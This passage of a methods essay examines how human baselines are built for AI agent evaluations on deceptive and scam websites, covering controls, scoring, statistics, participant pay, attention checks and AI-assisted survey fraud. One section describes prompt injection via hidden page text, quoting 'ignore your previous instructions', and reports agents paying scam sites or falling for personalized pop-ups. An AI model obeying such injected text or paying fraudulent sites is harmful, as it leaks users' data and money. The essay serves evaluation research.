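The final rates matter to users because they pay for the insurance whatever the reason it was selected. A claim about susceptibility depends instead on how much the rates increased over a control. Only DECEPTICON's generated websites had the necessary controls, so some of the failures recorded elsewhere could reflect ordinary preferences.

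Wu and colleagues used a different sort of control, building 53 legitimate websites by the same procedure as the scam sites. The agents completed between 94% and 100% of the tasks on them. An agent that refused to buy anything would avoid every scam but fail this test. These controls are better for detecting excessive caution than for measuring the effect of a particular trick, because they don't show how often an agent would have paid on the same page without the fraudulent terms.

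### Scoring both sides alike

The simplest way for an agent to avoid a dark pattern is never to reach it. Cuvin and colleagues' results for smaller models show how misleading this can be. The last column below assumes that runs that failed outright never triggered the pattern:

| Agent | Fell for the pattern | Failed outright | Fell, among the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.3% | 65.0% | 67% |
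| Nemotron Nano 12B | 23.3% | 70.0% | 78% |
| GLM-4.5V, element coordinates only | 6.7% | 93.3% | 100% |
| GLM-4.5V, labeled screenshot | 65.0% | 11.7% | 74% |

The first three agents fell for fewer patterns than people did (31.0%), but only because they could barely use the websites. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating failure rates only from runs that reached the deceptive element. But a weak agent may get that far on only a few tasks, probably the easier ones.

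Guo and colleagues excluded some runs in which the pattern did appear, such as when an agent kept reloading a page to get rid of a pop-up until it ran out of attempts. For OpenAI's computer-use model, they excluded 12.8% of tasks. Its published avoidance rate was 63.7%, but it would be 56% if every excluded run counted as a failure and 68% if every one counted as avoidance. For people, these bounds are 65% and 69%. The gap between the model and people could therefore be as large as 13 points or close to zero.

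The comparison also needs a consistent rule for pauses. ScamWorld puts an agent that stops to ask a question in a separate "failed" category unless it also warns the user. Counting the question as safe or telling the agent to go ahead could also be reasonable, but researchers should apply the same rule when a human participant asks them what to do.

Unread information is hard to score because failing to read something isn't the same as being harmed by it. Under SusBench's rule for hidden information, someone who clicked, read about an extra fee and paid it anyway would pass, while someone who never clicked and then abandoned the purchase could fail. Depending on how the researchers built the page, an agent that reads page code might already have the hidden text and so have no reason to click.

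ScamWorld handles this better by requiring a visible sign of fraud to appear before the final action, such as a payment, and counting a failure only if the agent takes that action. This doesn't prove that the agent read the sign, but it ensures that the measured outcome is a decision with consequences.

### Testing the right people

The participants should resemble the people the agent would act for. SusBench's participants were young, and 27 of the 29 shopped online at least about once a week. Several described habits developed over the years, such as closing every pop-up without reading it. SusBench cites earlier experiments in which older and less educated consumers were more susceptible to dark patterns, and acknowledges that its results may not apply to other groups.

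The same agent could be a good choice for one person and a bad choice for another. An agent that falls for 35% of patterns adds risk for a frequent shopper who falls for 30% and reduces it for someone who falls for 50%. People who find websites confusing have the most to gain from delegating, but they are largely missing from these studies. A baseline of confident young shoppers probably makes agents look worse than they would be for those users.

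Researchers could recruit separate groups by age and shopping experience and report a susceptibility rate for each. An overall average would be useful only if the mix of participants matched that of the agent's likely users.

### Equal conditions or realistic ones

Psychologist Chaz Firestone made the general case for matching conditions in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). Competence is what a system is capable of, and performance is what it does under particular constraints. A machine that fails where people succeed may lack the ability, or it may have had worse input or fewer ways to answer. Firestone called for "species-fair" comparisons, which researchers can make by giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, or adapting the task so that both can show their competence.

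A study of deceptive websites could give people and agents the same kind of input by restricting agents to screenshots or asking people to shop using only a text outline of the page. If the gap in susceptibility disappeared, the original difference probably came from the input. A gap that remained would be better evidence of a difference in judgment.

One objection to equalizing conditions is that they aren't equal in real life. When a user delegates their shopping, an agent that can read page code and never gets bored replaces a person who remembers what they bought last month and worries about the bill. If reading page code helps the agent close pop-ups, the user benefits whether or not the comparison was fair.

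Both arguments are right, but they support different claims. Matched conditions are best for learning whether a model is worse than people at recognizing deception. A comparison meant to inform whether to delegate should instead test the agent with its usual tools and the person with their usual motivation. The existing experiments fully meet neither standard, since their agents had roughly the tools they would have in use, while their participants spent pretend money on unfamiliar tasks. Both purposes require control tasks and consistent scoring.

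### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

Guo and colleagues found no significant differences between people and agents, and concluded that the two performed comparably overall. They also suggested that agents could stand in for young, well-educated shoppers when designers or regulators test websites. That would require evidence that people and agents perform nearly equally, which a lack of significant differences does not provide.

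A small study can easily miss a large gap. With n attempts on each side and success rates around p, the smallest gap that a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

> (1.96 + 0.84) × √( 2p(1 − p) / n )

SusBench had about 34 human attempts per pattern. For a pattern that people avoid about 60% of the time, the formula gives a detectable gap of 33 percentage points, which rises to about 52 points after the strictest step of the correction for 135 comparisons. The largest gap between people and any agent on any pattern was 31 points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on preselection. The study therefore had little chance of finding a significant difference on any single pattern, even if several existed.

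The overall comparison is more precise because it pools about 300 attempts on each side. Its margin of error is still about 8 points in either direction, assuming the attempts are independent.

An equivalence test is used to show that two rates are close. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, which is the largest gap they would consider unimportant. The starting assumption is that the true gap is at least that large, and the data must rule this out in both directions. At the usual 5% level, this means the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely within the margin.

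SusBench had no such margin. With a margin of 10 percentage points, chosen here only as an illustration, its published results would give:

| Agent | Avoidance compared with people | 90% interval | Equivalent within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Browser Use | +0.8 points | −5.5 to +7.1 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Browser Use | −1.5 | −7.9 to +4.9 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Browser Use | −3.7 | −10.1 to +2.7 | No |
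| OpenAI's computer-use model | −3.8 | −10.3 to +2.7 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's tool | −5.1 | −11.6 to +1.4 | No |

These intervals also treat attempts as independent. Accounting for clustering by participant would widen them, while matching people and agents on the same tasks could narrow them. The three agents that fail the test aren't necessarily 10 points worse than people, but the data can't rule it out. None of the five agents would pass with a margin of 5 points.

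The margin has to be chosen before anyone sees the results, because someone who has seen the table could choose 12 points and declare all five agents equivalent. It should depend on the decision at stake. If a shopper meets 100 dark patterns a year, an agent that is 10 points worse would fall for 10 more of them, which may be tolerable for newsletter sign-ups but not for paid subscriptions. If the only concern is that the agent might be worse, a non-inferiority test is enough, because there is no need to rule out that the agent is much better.

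Showing equivalence within a narrower margin takes many more attempts. If people and an agent both avoid 67.5% of patterns, each side needs about 380 independent attempts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 percentage points, and about 1,500 for 5 points. Showing that agents can stand in for people on each of nine patterns would take thousands of attempts, and even then, similar rates wouldn't show that they fail for the same reasons.

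### Attacks without a human counterpart

Some attacks work only on agents. For example, a web page's code can include text that visitors never see, instructing an agent to send the user's address elsewhere. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model processes. The human failure rate is zero because the attack never reaches people, so it doesn't measure their judgment. The comparison is still relevant to delegation, because the user takes on a risk they wouldn't face alone, but measuring that risk doesn't require recruiting human participants.

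Showing the hidden text to people wouldn't make the test fair either, because a person who reads "ignore your previous instructions" on a shopping site has no reason to obey it. The closest human equivalent might be a forged email from a manager, which also exploits confusion about who has the authority to give orders, but testing that would be a different experiment.

Other attacks can affect both people and agents, but their designers have tuned them against one of the two. Commercial dark patterns evolved to work on human customers, so testing agents on them shows how well tricks aimed at people work on software. Cuvin and colleagues' method for generating websites could have produced dark patterns tuned to agents instead. An AI model designed each pattern, and an agent then attempted the task. The model could have used that attempt to make the next version harder to resist, but the researchers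 ran only one round to avoid tailoring the patterns to the agent. People then checked the results and rejected almost 70% of the candidate tasks.

Even light tailoring can make pop-ups more effective against agents. In WebDecept, by Shi and colleagues, a separate model wrote each personalized message after seeing the user's goal. With only a brief warning in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an unsafe action in 62% of runs with the standard pop-up and 100% with the personalized one. The rate rose from 53% to 83% for GPT-4o, but only from 0% to 2% for GPT-5.1. Personalized advertising works on people too, but the study didn't test people, so we can't tell whether this kind of tailoring harms agents more than people.

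For a fairer test, researchers could give attackers the same number of attempts to refine a page against people as against an agent, then test both people and agents on both sets of pages. The results might change quickly once agents make up a large share of customers, because websites will have a reason to optimize for them.

### When the agent's own failure rate is enough

Neither ScamWorld nor WebDecept has a human baseline, which limits what they can show about delegation. But an absolute failure rate is often the better measure for a developer deciding whether an agent is safe to release.

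Human performance is too low a standard for verifying a checkout total. In WebDecept, GPT-5.1 paid every time when the total was 20% too high, although its safety rules explicitly told it to check the arithmetic. It missed fewer overcharges of 50% and 100%. Many people would probably miss a 20% overcharge too, and if they missed it as often as the agent, delegating the purchase would add no risk. The agent's failure would still be a serious defect, because software can add up a bill reliably and the developer could require that check before every payment.

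An absolute rate is also more useful when a single failure could do serious damage, or when the agent does work that nobody would otherwise do. For example, a company might use agents to compare thousands of suppliers' websites every night, which no person would have done. It needs to know how many fraudulent payments to expect and whether it can afford them.

For ScamWorld, Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 scam websites in 26 languages and tested agents based on six models from different companies. The agents took the harmful final action in 11% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, the lowest rate, and 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the highest. They went ahead with 28% of scams that asked for payments but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to cryptocurrency wallets. When asked directly whether each site was a scam, the agents correctly identified 97% of the scams.

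No human baseline is necessary to conclude that an agent shouldn't send money to more than a tenth of the scams it meets. But 11% isn't the chance that a purchase on the open web will go wrong, because each test began with the agent already on a website. The expected loss from fraud depends on three things:

> expected loss = number of scam sites reached × share that deceive × average loss per scam

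An agent that is less likely than its user to fall for a given scam could still lose more money if it follows more unfamiliar links. A baseline that starts on the scam site can't measure how often the agent or the user would reach one. The benchmark sites are also unusual because the researchers made sure each one showed a sign of fraud before the payment. They added this sign themselves to about half of the sites, based on how that type of scam works.

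Someone deciding whether to delegate a task to an agent still needs to know how people do on the same sites. At two minutes per task and $15 an hour, as in DECEPTICON, five human attempts at each of ScamWorld's 377 scam tasks would cost less than $1,000 in pay. Recruiting speakers of 26 languages would add to the cost, but an English-only baseline would be a cheap way to start.

### Equal averages with unequal risks

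Two groups with the same average failure rate can pose very different risks. Suppose that people and an agent both fall for 10% of scams. If every scam fools a random 10% of its human visitors, no scam works much better than the others. But if the agent always falls for one scam in ten and never for the rest, criminals can try many designs and advertise the one that works. That scam would deceive every copy of the agent that visits, so the agent's effective failure rate could approach 100%.

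The spread of possible outcomes also changes. If N agents each have a failure rate of p, and r is the correlation between any two agents' failures, the variance in the number of failures is

> N × p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

The last factor also widened the error bars when each participant made several attempts. If 1,000 agents each meet a scam and p is 10%, an average of 100 will fail, whatever the correlation between their failures. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 9, so the total will usually be between 80 and 120. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 165. If the agents always fail together, there are either no failures or 1,000. The difference would matter a great deal to a bank or insurer covering the losses.

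ScamWorld shows that even models from different companies tend to fail on the same websites. If the six models had failed independently at their average rates, only about one website in 13,000 would have deceived all six. In fact, 13 of the 363 websites did. Another 186 deceived none of them, compared with about 80 expected under independence. The hardest fifth of the websites accounted for 67% of all failures. These websites tended to look like ordinary shops or services, with plausible addresses and requests for ordinary payments.

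Copies of one model are probably more alike than different models are, but Wu and colleagues ran each model only once per task, so their results can't show how consistently a model fails on the same site. Cuvin and colleagues ran each agent ten times on every task. Their data could show whether an agent with a 70% failure rate fails some of the time on most tasks or every time on 70% of them.

People's failures cluster on certain websites too, since a convincing scam fools many visitors. A fair comparison would therefore look at how much failure rates vary across websites for people and for agents. This requires testing several people and running the agent several times on each site. Reporting the failure rate on the worst tenth of websites alongside the average would better show what a criminal could exploit.

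One advantage of shared weaknesses is that a single change can fix every copy. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites might be scams, the share of payment scams that deceived three of the models fell from 34% to 2%. The same models still completed 154 of 159 tasks on legitimate websites. Developers could quickly add such a warning for all their users, but teaching millions of people the same caution would take years.

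## Checking that participants tried, paid attention and worked unaided

Even a carefully matched comparison can mislead if the participants hurry, skip the instructions or get a chatbot to do the work. Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. For example, paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to try harder but also to look the answers up.

### Paying for effort

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, tested the effect of a bonus while preparing a study of how well people answer exam questions alone and with a chatbot. They ran two pilots on Prolific. In the first, they paid 100 people $5 for a task of about 25 minutes. In the second, they paid 60 people $5 plus a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer, up to $1.30. The pilots shared three sets of mathematics questions, three models and three ways of answering, giving 27 comparisons. People offered the bonus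 were more accurate in 19 of these, and by about 3 percentage points overall.

This is weak evidence that the bonus worked. If it had no effect and the comparisons were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about 5% of the time. But the same participants contributed to several comparisons, so it would happen by chance more often than that. The bonus was also tiny. Someone who worked longer on a question and raised their chance of getting it right by 10 percentage points would earn one more cent on average.

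*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much people earned for performing well. The most common result was no effect on average performance, although higher pay usually made results less variable. Incentives helped most on tasks where more effort improves performance, such as memory and clerical work. In one experiment it describes, people studied 28 accounting controls. Those on a flat fee later recalled 9.8 of them on average, and those paid for each correct item recalled 12.0. When people only had to recognize the controls on a list, the averages were 15.8 and 16.3.

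Incentives can also hurt performance. In another experiment from the review, people were given a formula that was right 70% of the time and asked to predict which students had won honors. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66% right, while paid participants tended to abandon it for their own judgment and got 63% right.

This suggests that in agent evaluations, bonuses would raise human scores most on tedious tasks, such as finding the cheapest blanket in ten pages of results. They would probably help less on a cryptography challenge, because people who have never learned the necessary technique can't make up for that by concentrating harder.

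Raising bonuses has diminishing returns. Camerer and Hogarth found that introducing a small incentive made a difference more often than raising an existing one. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave some of 1,236 students in Nairobi very high stakes on reasoning problems. Those students took 40% longer to respond but did barely better, if at all.

A bonus can be too small, though. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) found that small bonuses had little or no effect on online workers, while sufficiently large ones improved their work. Gneezy's *Experimental methods* describes a test in which people paid a small amount for solving IQ questions did worse than people paid nothing. *What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) found no such harm from paying very little per unit of work. Baseliners usually expect payment anyway, so a small bonus is more likely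 to be useless than harmful.

How pay depends on the work probably matters more than the total amount paid. Suppose a baseliner has 12 tasks and can either work carefully for two hours and get 90% of them right, or hurry through them in one hour and get 60% right.

| Pay | Careful worker earns | Hurried worker earns | Gain from the extra hour | Behavior rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 for the set | $24 | $24 | $0 | Finishing, at any quality |
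| $24 plus $1 per correct answer | $34.80 | $31.20 | $3.60 | Checking answers, or looking them up |
| $12 an hour | $24 | $12 | $12 | Persisting, or working slowly |
| $24 plus $10 for finishing within an hour | $24 | $34 | −$10 | Guessing and giving up early |

At ChatBench's rate of 10 cents per correct answer, the extra hour would earn a participant 36 cents. METR's speed bonus rewarded guessing and quitting. A prize for first place, as in forecasting tournaments, rewards gambling.

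Hourly pay with an accuracy bonus looks like the best choice when the baseline is a success rate. It is less suitable when the baseline is a completion time, because it gives people no reason to finish promptly. Researchers could still use it if they recorded the sessions and subtracted idle time.

### What attention checks detect

Pay gives people a reason to concentrate, and attention checks are meant to find those who don't. The main kinds detect different things:

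| Check | Example | What it can detect | Why its result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed answer | An item that tells people to choose "strongly agree" | Clicking without reading | People who skim can still spot an obvious instruction |
| Comprehension question | "What were you asked to buy?" | Not understanding or remembering the task | Attentive people forget details |
| Timing | Finishing much faster than everyone else | Skimming or guessing | Experienced people are fast too |
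| Repeated item | Asking for age at the start and again at the end | Random answers or a made-up identity | Careless people still know their age |
| Leaving the page | The browser records a switch to another window | Distraction or outside help | A phone on the desk leaves no trace |

Different checks catch only some of the same participants. *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising* cites evidence that people who fail questions telling them which answer to choose are also more likely to speed through a survey. But in *Distinct Rhythmic Competencies Identified via Internet‐Based Assessment*, an online study of musical rhythm, only three of the 38 participants who left the study's window at some point failed an attention check.

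The choice of check can determine who stays in a baseline. In *As warm as competent, really?*, a study of stereotypes about autism, 99.85% of participants passed the first of three checks, 82.61% passed the second and 88.16% passed the third. Using only the first check would have excluded almost nobody, while using only the second would have excluded about one person in six.

Many people who fail a check were probably paying attention. *Judging the unseen*, a study of how people view defendants with brain injuries, asked three comprehension questions about a short scenario. It excluded the six people who missed two or more and kept 174, of whom 48 had missed one, usually the location of the assault. Some had chosen a cinema instead of a theater. Requiring three correct answers would have raised the exclusion rate from 3% to 30%, mostly by removing people who had understood the scenario but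 misremembered a detail.

False exclusions are a particular problem when few people are inattentive. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 participants aren't paying attention. A check that catches 80% of them and wrongly fails 5% of everyone else would exclude 40 inattentive people and about 48 attentive ones, so more than half of the exclusions would be mistakes.

Researchers can respond to a failed check without excluding the participant completely. *Remote digital cognitive assessment for aging and dementia* describes a study that kept people who failed one check and discarded only their results on the task where they failed it. In *Examining Emailed Feedback as Boosters After a College Drinking Intervention*, participants who miss a check see a message asking them to read carefully, and must correct their answer before continuing. This second method could work well for a baseline on office tasks,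 but in a study of deceptive websites it would warn people to be careful just before the researchers measured how careful they were.

### When inattention is part of the result

Attention checks cause a deeper problem in susceptibility studies because inattention is one of the reasons dark patterns work. Suppose that 20% of participants are inattentive and fall for 60% of tricks, while the rest fall for 25%:

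> overall rate = 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 25% = 32%

If the researchers exclude everyone who is inattentive, the rate drops to 25%. An agent that falls for 28% of the same tricks is safer than the full group but riskier than the filtered one, so whether the agent looks safer than people depends on the exclusion rule. A realistic check would give a rate between those of the two groups. For example, a check that removed three quarters of the inattentive people and a tenth of the attentive ones would give a rate of about 27%.

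The unfiltered figure could be too high or too low for ordinary shopping, because a single session can't distinguish people who rush only to get paid for the study from people who also shop that way at home. The rate that matters is 28.5% if 10% of people are inattentive when they spend their own money, and 39% if 40% are.

Inattention can also protect people. Some SusBench participants defended themselves effectively by closing every pop-up without reading it, so excluding them for inattention could raise the human failure rate.

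A good check for these studies would test whether participants were doing the task at all. Researchers could ask them at the end what they had been told to buy, or flag sessions in which they clicked through without looking for the product. Researchers shouldn't exclude people for missing the fee or the ticked box, because that is the outcome they are trying to measure. In studies with a control task, if pop-ups in the deceptive version annoy people into giving up, more of them will fail a later check there than in the control, and excluding them will leave two groups that are no longer comparable.

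Researchers should set the exclusion rules before collecting data and report the result with and without the exclusions. Otherwise, someone with five possible checks can try them all and keep the one that gives the result they want. Chang and colleagues registered their rules in advance. They kept people who finished the study and passed its attention check, and used only the first attempt from anyone who had restarted. These rules excluded little data, since 99.5% of workers passed the check and only 3% had restarted. They also released the filtered and unfiltered data from the main study.

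### Participants who use AI

Attention checks can't show whether the participant did the work. Before agents could complete whole studies, the main concern was people pasting questions into a chatbot. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, cite an experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues in which up to 24% of crowd workers used a language model despite being asked not to. Asking people not to use AI and blocking copy and paste both reduced its use somewhat.

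Rilla and colleagues had the same trouble in their own pilot on Prolific, where 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Copying isn't proof of AI use, but some answers were hard to explain otherwise, such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do."

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, then showed that software could fill in a whole survey by itself. It used OpenAI's o4-mini and a prompt of about 500 words. It adopted an invented identity, kept a record of its earlier answers and typed one key at a time, with typos. In 6,000 trials, 300 on each of 20 standard attention checks, it made 10 errors, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as writing Fortran code.

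A fraudulent participant has to do more than pass a survey's checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood's experiment never tested whether an agent could join a recruitment platform and stay there undetected. They point out that platforms such as Prolific verify devices, keep long-term records of each participant and look for unusual patterns across studies. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction between passing a survey's checks and passing a platform's is sound. Identity checks don't stop a person who consults a chatbot, however, because that person already has a genuine account.

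Prolific has also built a tool to detect AI responses. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool caught all 125 AI-completed surveys in a test and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. A study led by a Prolific researcher then found that it flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for online piecework. Prolific funded the study, and Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the tool because the company hasn't made it available. The 125 AI surveys came from only five systems, so the test is weak evidence of how well the tool would catch agents built to avoid detection.

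Better evidence comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several AI agents. More than 16% of the people failed some of these tests, too many for those tests to be useful for detecting AI. The researchers chose the five that worked best and counted a response as suspicious if it failed any of them. They looked for unnatural typing, answers that followed instructions invisible to human readers, and other signs of automation.

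| Source | Responses | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate wasn't significantly different from that of the people tested in person. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, the true share of agents is

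> (share flagged − 2.4%) / (1 − 2.4%)

That works out to about 4% on Prolific and 40% on Mechanical Turk. Even these figures may be too high, since people at home can fail by pasting in an answer, which the supervised participants had little chance to do. But the tests may also miss people who get AI help with only some answers.

One agent evaded every test it faced, but its designer knew the tests and could practice against them. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would make money this way. That is less reassuring for expert baselines, because somebody who earns $50 an hour or a large bonus for a software task can easily afford $6 for an agent, and agents may do the task well.

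When participants use AI, the human baseline moves toward the agents' score. Suppose people fall for 30% of dark patterns and agents for 70%. If 6% of participants secretly let an agent do the study, the measured human rate will be 32.4%, which is a minor error. If 24% do, it will be 39.6%, and the gap between people and agents will shrink from 40 points to about 30. DECEPTICON recruited through Prolific, where the lower share now looks more plausible, but a study that recruits elsewhere could have a much larger error.

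Some bad responses come from people rather than AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes the researcher Litman's evidence that many apparent bots were people in other countries who knew little English and were taking surveys for money. For an expert baseline, the equivalent is an applicant who invents ten years of security experience. A typing test would not detect that, but a short interview might.

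### Supervision and recording

Watching people work is the most reliable way to check for outside help, but it costs more and intrudes further. The staff time below is for 100 one-hour sessions, assuming that researchers watch a random fifth of any recordings at double speed:

| Method | Staff time | What it can catch | What participants give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging typing and pasting | Setup only | Agents and pasted answers | Little, if the log leaves out passwords |
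| Screen recording | 10 hours | AI use on the same screen | Privacy of anything they open |
| Screen and webcam recording | 10 hours | Some use of a phone or a helper in the room | Privacy of their face and home |
| Live video call | 100 hours | Most outside help, and a false identity | The same, with a stranger watching |

At $40 an hour, live supervision would cost $4,000. Reviewing a random fifth of the recordings would cost $400 but miss more AI use. If six of the 100 participants used AI, the sample would have about a 75% chance of including at least one of them, but on average it would leave out nearly five. Telling participants that reviewers will check some recordings should discourage a few from using AI.

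Rilla and colleagues consider live sessions the strongest form of verification, but warn that they place demands on staff and that recordings raise privacy concerns. Recording is the only practical choice for tasks that last many hours, as METR's often did. It also seems better for susceptibility studies, because people probably read a checkout page more carefully when a researcher is watching. Participants should use made-up accounts and payment details so the recordings don't capture real ones.

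Chang and colleagues looked for signs of cheating in the answers. Accuracy rose by 3 points between the pilots when they added the bonus, which looked more like effort; a sudden jump would have suggested that people were using outside tools. They also found that in 63 of 66 cases where someone corrected a wrong answer after using the study's chatbot, the new answer matched the chatbot's. This second check is free, but it can't reveal help that people received before their first answer.

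### Developers who won't work without AI

All of these methods depend on finding people willing to work unaided. In February, METR (2026) reported that finding them had become difficult in its experiment on whether AI speeds up experienced open-source developers. Developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR started a second round that August with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group.

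More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours," when the same work would take 20 hours by hand. Some left tasks unfinished after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it.

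METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks the refusals were due mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI and partly to the pay cut. Since both changed between the two rounds, the experiment can't separate their effects.

The missing tasks make AI look less useful than it is. If a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for a third of them and makes no difference to the rest, the average saving is 17%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving falls to 10%. In the second round, METR estimated that AI saved returning developers 18% of their time and new ones 4%, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. METR thinks both are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) offers some support, estimating a 12% speedup on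 tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

A human baseline uses tasks that the researchers choose, so developers can't withhold the ones that would be painful without AI, though they can still give up on them. Who agrees to take part is a larger problem, and here the two causes may work in opposite directions. People who rely heavily on AI may be slow without it, so their absence would make the remaining group faster than developers in general. For example, if half of all developers would take six hours unaided and the other half four, the average is five hours. If 60% of the slower half and 20% of the faster half decline, those who remain average 4 hours 40 minutes.

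Lower pay probably has the opposite effect. Fifty dollars an hour is about a third of the Google engineer's salary METR has used for comparison, so developers with the best-paid alternatives are the most likely to decline. If they are also the most skilled, the remaining group will be slower. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and researchers can't work it out from only the people who accepted. Recording how many people declined, and asking them why, would at least show how serious the problem might be.

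METR is considering higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments. It might also assign each developer to use AI on every task or on none, but expects this to make the refusals worse. Allowing AI also makes the hours developers report for a task much less meaningful, because they often start something else while waiting for an agent.

### Whether people should still work unaided

If so few developers work without AI, it is unclear what a baseline of people working without it represents. Rilla and colleagues raise the same question about behavioral research, where using a language model may eventually count as ordinary human behavior.

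Whether participants used a chatbot can determine whether an agent scores above or below the human baseline. In ChatBench's main study, people answered 41% of high-school mathematics questions correctly on their own and 70% with GPT-4o available from the start. GPT-4o alone answered 85% correctly. An agent scoring 60% would therefore beat people working alone but not people with GPT-4o. GPT-4o is an old model and the gaps would differ today, but the comparison could still reverse for any agent that scores between the two groups.

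If a baseline is meant to help people decide whether to delegate work to an agent, participants should be able to use whatever AI they normally work with. A company whose programmers all have an AI assistant learns little from how they would do without one. But most shoppers probably still read the checkout page themselves, so an unaided person remains the natural baseline for tests on deceptive websites.

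Unaided baselines are still necessary when an evaluation measures tasks by how long they take people. If baseliners in 2025 worked alone and those in 2027 use AI, a task that took eight hours might take two, and an unchanged agent's measured time horizon would shrink. Tests of whether AI gives attackers new abilities also need a group without the model under test, but that group should have the older tools that attackers already use.

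Where the budget allows, researchers should test people working with AI and people working unaided on the same tasks. A baseline of people with AI goes out of date as soon as a better model is released, so researchers have to report which model was used and will need to repeat the baseline. An unaided baseline lasts longer but will probably become harder to collect, as fewer people are willing to work without AI or stay practised at it. Researchers therefore have good reason to pay for unaided baselines now, especially on long tasks, and to keep the recordings.

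## What reports disclose and what standards require

Readers can't judge how a human baseline was collected unless researchers describe the process, and most descriptions leave out a great deal. Kang and colleagues, who also tested people on images, audited the reports that introduced 101 vision-language benchmarks from one testing toolkit as of January 2026. A language model helped them find the relevant passages, and one of them checked every entry.

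| Detail given | Reports, out of 101 |
|---|---|
| Any human baseline | 49 |
| A human score | 47 |
| Number of participants | At most 21 |
| Time limit | 1 |
| Screen resolution | 1 |

Kang and colleagues describe this as a gap in documentation, since the original studies may have been careful but don't give enough detail for anyone to tell. They tested their own participants on questions from three of the benchmarks. On one, the participants scored 87.5%, against a published human score of 89.5%, and on another they fell 13 points short of the published score. On the third, V\*, they scored 60.6% at best, against a published score of 98.95%, and guessing would have scored 50%.

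The questions in V\* are about small details in large images, and the participants couldn't zoom in, which may explain much of the gap. The answer format can't explain the gap, because the new participants chose between only two options, which should have made the questions easier. V\* was also the only benchmark whose report gave the screen resolution, so that detail wasn't enough to make the score reproducible.

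The audit covers single questions about images, so its percentages may not carry over to agent benchmarks, but agent benchmarks seem to have similar gaps in reporting. WebArena, VisualWebArena, OSWorld, GAIA and BrowseComp all report a human score, but only two of the five papers gave the number of participants in their main text, one gave a time limit, and none gave a rate of pay. These five well-known benchmarks aren't a random sample, but it would be surprising if lesser-known ones were better documented. A missing time limit also matters more for agent tasks, which can take hours.

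### The human-baseline items in STREAM

The most specific requirements come from STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed for chemical and biological tests in AI companies' model reports. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point for meeting a criterion fully and half a point for meeting the minimum. Three criteria apply when there is a human baseline:

| Criterion | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
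|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications; for experts, their field and their education or experience | How the evaluators recruited them, and anything likely to bias the sample |
| Results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and important differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources, such as internet access | How the evaluators motivated people, how long a typical question took, and any problems, such as signs of low effort |

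McCaslin and colleagues ask for specific qualifications because "expert" can mean many things, and a person's expertise may have little bearing on the threat in question. They ask how the human and model versions of a test differ because evaluators often shorten or adapt tests for people. They note, citing a 2022 framework by Cowley and colleagues among other work, that a test built for models may need a new interface before people can take it.

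The argument for the criterion on conditions is that evaluators should put as much effort into getting the best performance from people as they do from models. A poorly motivated group sets a low baseline, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a company adds safeguards once a model outscores experts, and the model gets 55%. Experts who would have got 62% with proper pay and enough time might get 50% in a rush, so the model would cross the threshold because of how the company ran the human test. Experts who secretly used a chatbot could raise the baseline and make the model look less dangerous than it is.

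STREAM also requires the model report itself to include all of this information, even if someone else collected the baseline and described it in another paper. This would change how people use old scores, since a developer that quoted OSWorld's 72% would have to add that it came from computer science students who were new to the software.

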